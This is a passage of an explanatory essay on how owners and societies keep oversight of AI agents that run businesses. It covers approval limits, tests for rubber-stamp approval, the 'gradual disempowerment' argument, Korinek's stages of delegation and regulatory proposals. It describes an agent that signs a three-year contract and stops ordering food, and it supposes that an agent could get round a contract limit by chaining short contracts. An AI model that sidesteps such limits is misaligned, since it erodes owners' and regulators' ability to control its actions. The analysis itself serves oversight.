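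Random checks therefore suit frequent decisions that she can reverse. For strategy, she would need limits that stop the agent from acting until she has read the proposal, such as a ban on signing any contract longer than a year. Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, could not have signed its three-year electricity contract under that rule. An agent might still reach the same result through a series of short contracts, so she would also need to occasionally check where its small decisions were leading.

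An owner might accept 98 per cent of proposals because they are good, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. She could test herself by asking a colleague to slip in an occasional proposal with an obvious flaw, such as a contract with a supermarket that undercuts her cafés. If she approved those too, she would know that she was no longer making the decisions.

### Firms that stop asking

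Competition may force an owner to hand AI the decisions she would rather make herself. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms with strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage against firms that hand control to AI. Each firm delegates a little more because its rivals have, and those that refuse lose business. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power.

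The paper extends this reasoning from firms to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need workers who are reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI does the work, this dependence disappears and the deliberate controls weaken. Strikes have little effect when employers don't need the strikers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

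Influence in one area can lead to influence in another. For example, a company that profits from replacing staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would protect workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive government payments, but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The researchers warn that making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent either outcome, because the owners would still be competing.

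Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes a similar movement in four stages in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, his slides for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. AI starts as a tool that calculates while people decide, like a spreadsheet. It then becomes an adviser whose recommendations people approve, as in credit scoring. In the third stage, it is a delegated agent that decides how to pursue objectives people have set, as in algorithmic trading. In the last stage, it is an autonomous actor that interprets or sets the objectives.

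Korinek writes that we are "rapidly moving" from advisers to delegated agents, but the slides give examples, not measurements. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code fit the description, and so do the research agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. There is much less evidence for the last stage, partly because Korinek includes both interpreting an objective and setting one in it. Mona interpreted its objective when, to reduce waste, it stopped ordering food, but Andon Labs had set the aim of running a profitable café. Many agents have already reached the last stage if interpreting an objective is enough, but even the agents that run shops have not if they must set their own.

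An AI system is aligned if it does what people want, and he also separates whether it accomplishes its operator's goals from whether it harms everyone else. A system can do both. One of his examples is a recommendation engine that keeps people watching but polarises them. Keeping an executive in charge of such a system would not protect the people it harms if the executive wants the extra viewers.

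Critics have questioned how the slow loss of control is supposed to happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The accounts depend heavily on that assumption, because if AI systems stayed unreliable at some essential part of running a firm, companies that kept people in that role would have the advantage. Progress has also had interruptions, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company soon released a successor, so the episode is only mild evidence that firms can resist the pressure.

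How quickly a cautious firm would fall behind depends on how much caution slows its growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one that keeps consulting people grows by 8 per cent a year while its rival grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years the rival is 44 per cent larger, but the cautious firm still has about two-fifths of their combined business. If the rival grows by 18 per cent a year instead, it ends up nearly six times as large as the cautious firm. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a gap, such as the ease of copying an AI system, but no estimate of its size.

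How much a firm loses by waiting for approval also depends on the kind of decision. If an agent that could change prices every hour has to wait a day for approval, it makes one change a day instead of 24. A drinks company that launches a major product every three years loses only 1.3 per cent of that time if its directors spend two weeks reviewing the plan, and a review that prevented one disastrous launch in a decade could easily save more than it costs. Competition should therefore push firms to stop requiring approval for prices long before it pushes them to stop requiring it for strategy.

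Firms might still lose control of strategy in another way. If agents set the prices, choose the suppliers and decide which customers to pursue, then by the time a plan reaches the directors, it may be the only one that fits what the agents have already done. The directors would also have had little practice in making such choices. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon replace. That would make human review worse and give firms another reason to drop it. The model by Neshenko and Ryall suggests that managers whose agents are doing well would have little incentive to intervene.

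A rule that every large company must have human directors wouldn't be enough to keep people deciding strategy, because the directors could approve everything an AI system proposed. A rule that directors must be able to explain each major commitment and name an alternative they rejected would be harder to satisfy without thinking, though an LLM could write the explanation for them. To guard against that, a regulator could question directors in person, without their software. Complying would take every firm in the market about the same amount of time, so none would lose business to a rival by doing so. Foreign competitors outside the regulator's reach would still have an advantage, but it would be small if the rule applied only to decisions that companies make every few years.
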